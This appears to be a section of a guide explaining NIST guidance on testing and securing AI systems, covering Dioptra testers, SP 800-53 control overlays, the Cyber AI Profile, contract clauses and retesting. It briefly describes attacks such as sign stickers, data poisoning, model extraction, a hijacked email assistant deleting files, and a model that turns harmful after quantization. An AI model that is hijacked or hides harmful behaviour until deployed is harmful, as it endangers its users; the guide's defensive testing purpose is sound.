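Senior officials shouldn't have to interpret an epsilon. In a draft revision of its guidance on technology risk, NIST wants organizations to describe such risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026). The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), recommends passing entries from risk registers up to an organization-wide risk profile.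 "About 12 occasions a year when a bus may go too fast" would be a useful entry if it were listed with its assumptions, including the 50 stickers.

### Developers, buyers and auditors

NIST expects three kinds of users to test a model with Dioptra: its developer (first party), a buyer or evaluation laboratory (second party), and an auditor (third party).

A developer has the training data, the code and every version of the model, so it can run tests that nobody else can, such as deliberately poisoning the training set, and it can fix what it finds. If a developer reports that an attack succeeded, readers have little reason to doubt it. A report that every attack failed is weaker evidence, because the developer has a commercial reason to stop looking for weaknesses and may have tuned its defence to its own attacks.

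A buyer usually has only the finished product, as a full copy or through queries. The buyer also knows its own roads, cameras and fallback, so it can judge whether this version is good enough for this use. The department can conclude that the classifier shouldn't control its buses' speed, but not that the training data was clean or that another city should reject the product.

An auditor's access depends on the contract or rule behind the audit. An auditor who has the model, the data and the Dioptra snapshots can rerun the vendor's jobs, check that the numbers match, and then repeat the test on pictures the vendor hasn't seen. One who has only exported records can check whether they are consistent, but not whether the vendor deleted bad results. Both need a written requirement to judge compliance, because neither the taxonomy nor Dioptra supplies one.

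### NIST's control overlays

A control is a safeguard, such as limiting who can change a model. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a general catalogue of them. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to a particular kind of system. In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, with codes from the 2025 taxonomy beside the controls. These are some examples:

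| Control | Advice in the outline | Attack codes |
|---|---|---|
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk | .024, .026 |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Consider how even minor configuration changes affect the model | .022 |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | Don't deploy a model until it meets the organization's own metrics | .022 |
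| SC-05(03), denial-of-service monitoring | Treat activity outside performance thresholds as a possible attack | .031 |

The department's 80% requirement would fit under SA-15(01), although the organization still has to choose the number. NIST also proposes including SI-17, which covers fail-safe procedures. The switch to the map would fit naturally there, but the outline has no advice on SI-17 yet.

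The controls are only loosely matched to the attacks listed beside them. The two codes beside RA-05 are for targeted poisoning and model poisoning, but the advice is about scanning things like software libraries and model files. An ordinary scan wouldn't reveal that someone had poisoned the readings of one stop sign. The code beside SC-05(03) is for model extraction, but much of the advice concerns inputs that corrupt data or harm performance. A code beside a control is therefore a reason to test the control, which the department can do by running the same attack with the control on and off.

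The project is late. NIST planned to release a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved this to the third quarter, April to June 2026, and planned to finish the whole series in 2027. On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but the newest overlay text on its page was still the January outline. The outline's two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. NIST assumes a system whose failure would have a moderate impact, so a bus speed limiter would probably need stronger controls.

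### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate from its AI Risk Management Framework, groups security work into the functions Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The last three cover most of what the recovery exercise measured. A preliminary draft profile by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework to the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI.

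Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". A buyer can therefore use the preliminary draft for ideas but shouldn't cite it as a finished standard.

### Legal and contractual force

The 2025 taxonomy is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. A vendor therefore can't rely on the document itself as proof that it met a legal duty. The overlays are the clearest example of other NIST guidance that builds on the taxonomy. They could give its codes some practical influence, because US federal agencies already use SP 800-53 to choose their security controls, but NIST intends organizations to adapt the overlays as needed.

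Some sectors may have rules beyond NIST's voluntary guidance. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon separate instructions, so defence suppliers should check their contracts for additional requirements.

A contract can make either tool binding on the parties. If the department's contract only required the vendor to "test against AI 100-2 using Dioptra", a five-minute FGSM test might satisfy it. A better clause would require at least 80% robust accuracy against NISTAML.022 attacks (March 2025 edition) by an attacker who has a full copy of the model and uses two stickers covering at most 10% of the sign. It would also set a deadline for repairs, since the department spent most of the 16-day exercise waiting for the vendor.

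### When to test again

The outline's advice to scan at deployment, after a significant change and at regular intervals also suits attack tests. For the classifier, a significant change could be retraining, a new supplier of photographs, a different camera or a new version of the image-processing software.

Compressing the model is another reason to retest. Vendors often "quantize" a model to run on a small computer, storing each parameter as an 8-bit or 4-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. According to Vassilev and colleagues, quantization can amplify errors and make the model easier to attack. They also cite research in which a language model appeared harmless at full precision but became harmful after quantization. The department should therefore test the exact version that runs on the bus.

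The email company should retest when the assistant gets a new tool, because a hijacked assistant that can delete files is more dangerous than one that can only read them. It should also retest when the system prompt or the provider's model changes, and the provider may change the model without much notice. The company should check its short list against the new index of agentic attacks in NIST's draft taxonomy of November 2026.

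New attacks can make an old test result obsolete even if the product hasn't changed. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) applies Gödel's reasoning to prompts and concludes that no fixed set of guardrails, the rules that block forbidden requests, can stop every attack. This is the proof behind NIST's June 2026 announcement.

The proof concerns prompts, so it is more relevant to the email assistant than to the road signs. It also doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works. Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* reports NIST's view that organizations can still harden their systems. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that testing before deployment can block enough routes to make an attack not worth the effort.

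The department can retest each release by rerunning its saved Dioptra jobs, which takes little staff time and shows whether an old weakness has returned. It should pay for a new adaptive attack after any major change and perhaps once a year otherwise. The recovery exercise needs its own schedule because new control room staff or a new map could change the detection time even if the vendor hasn't updated the model.
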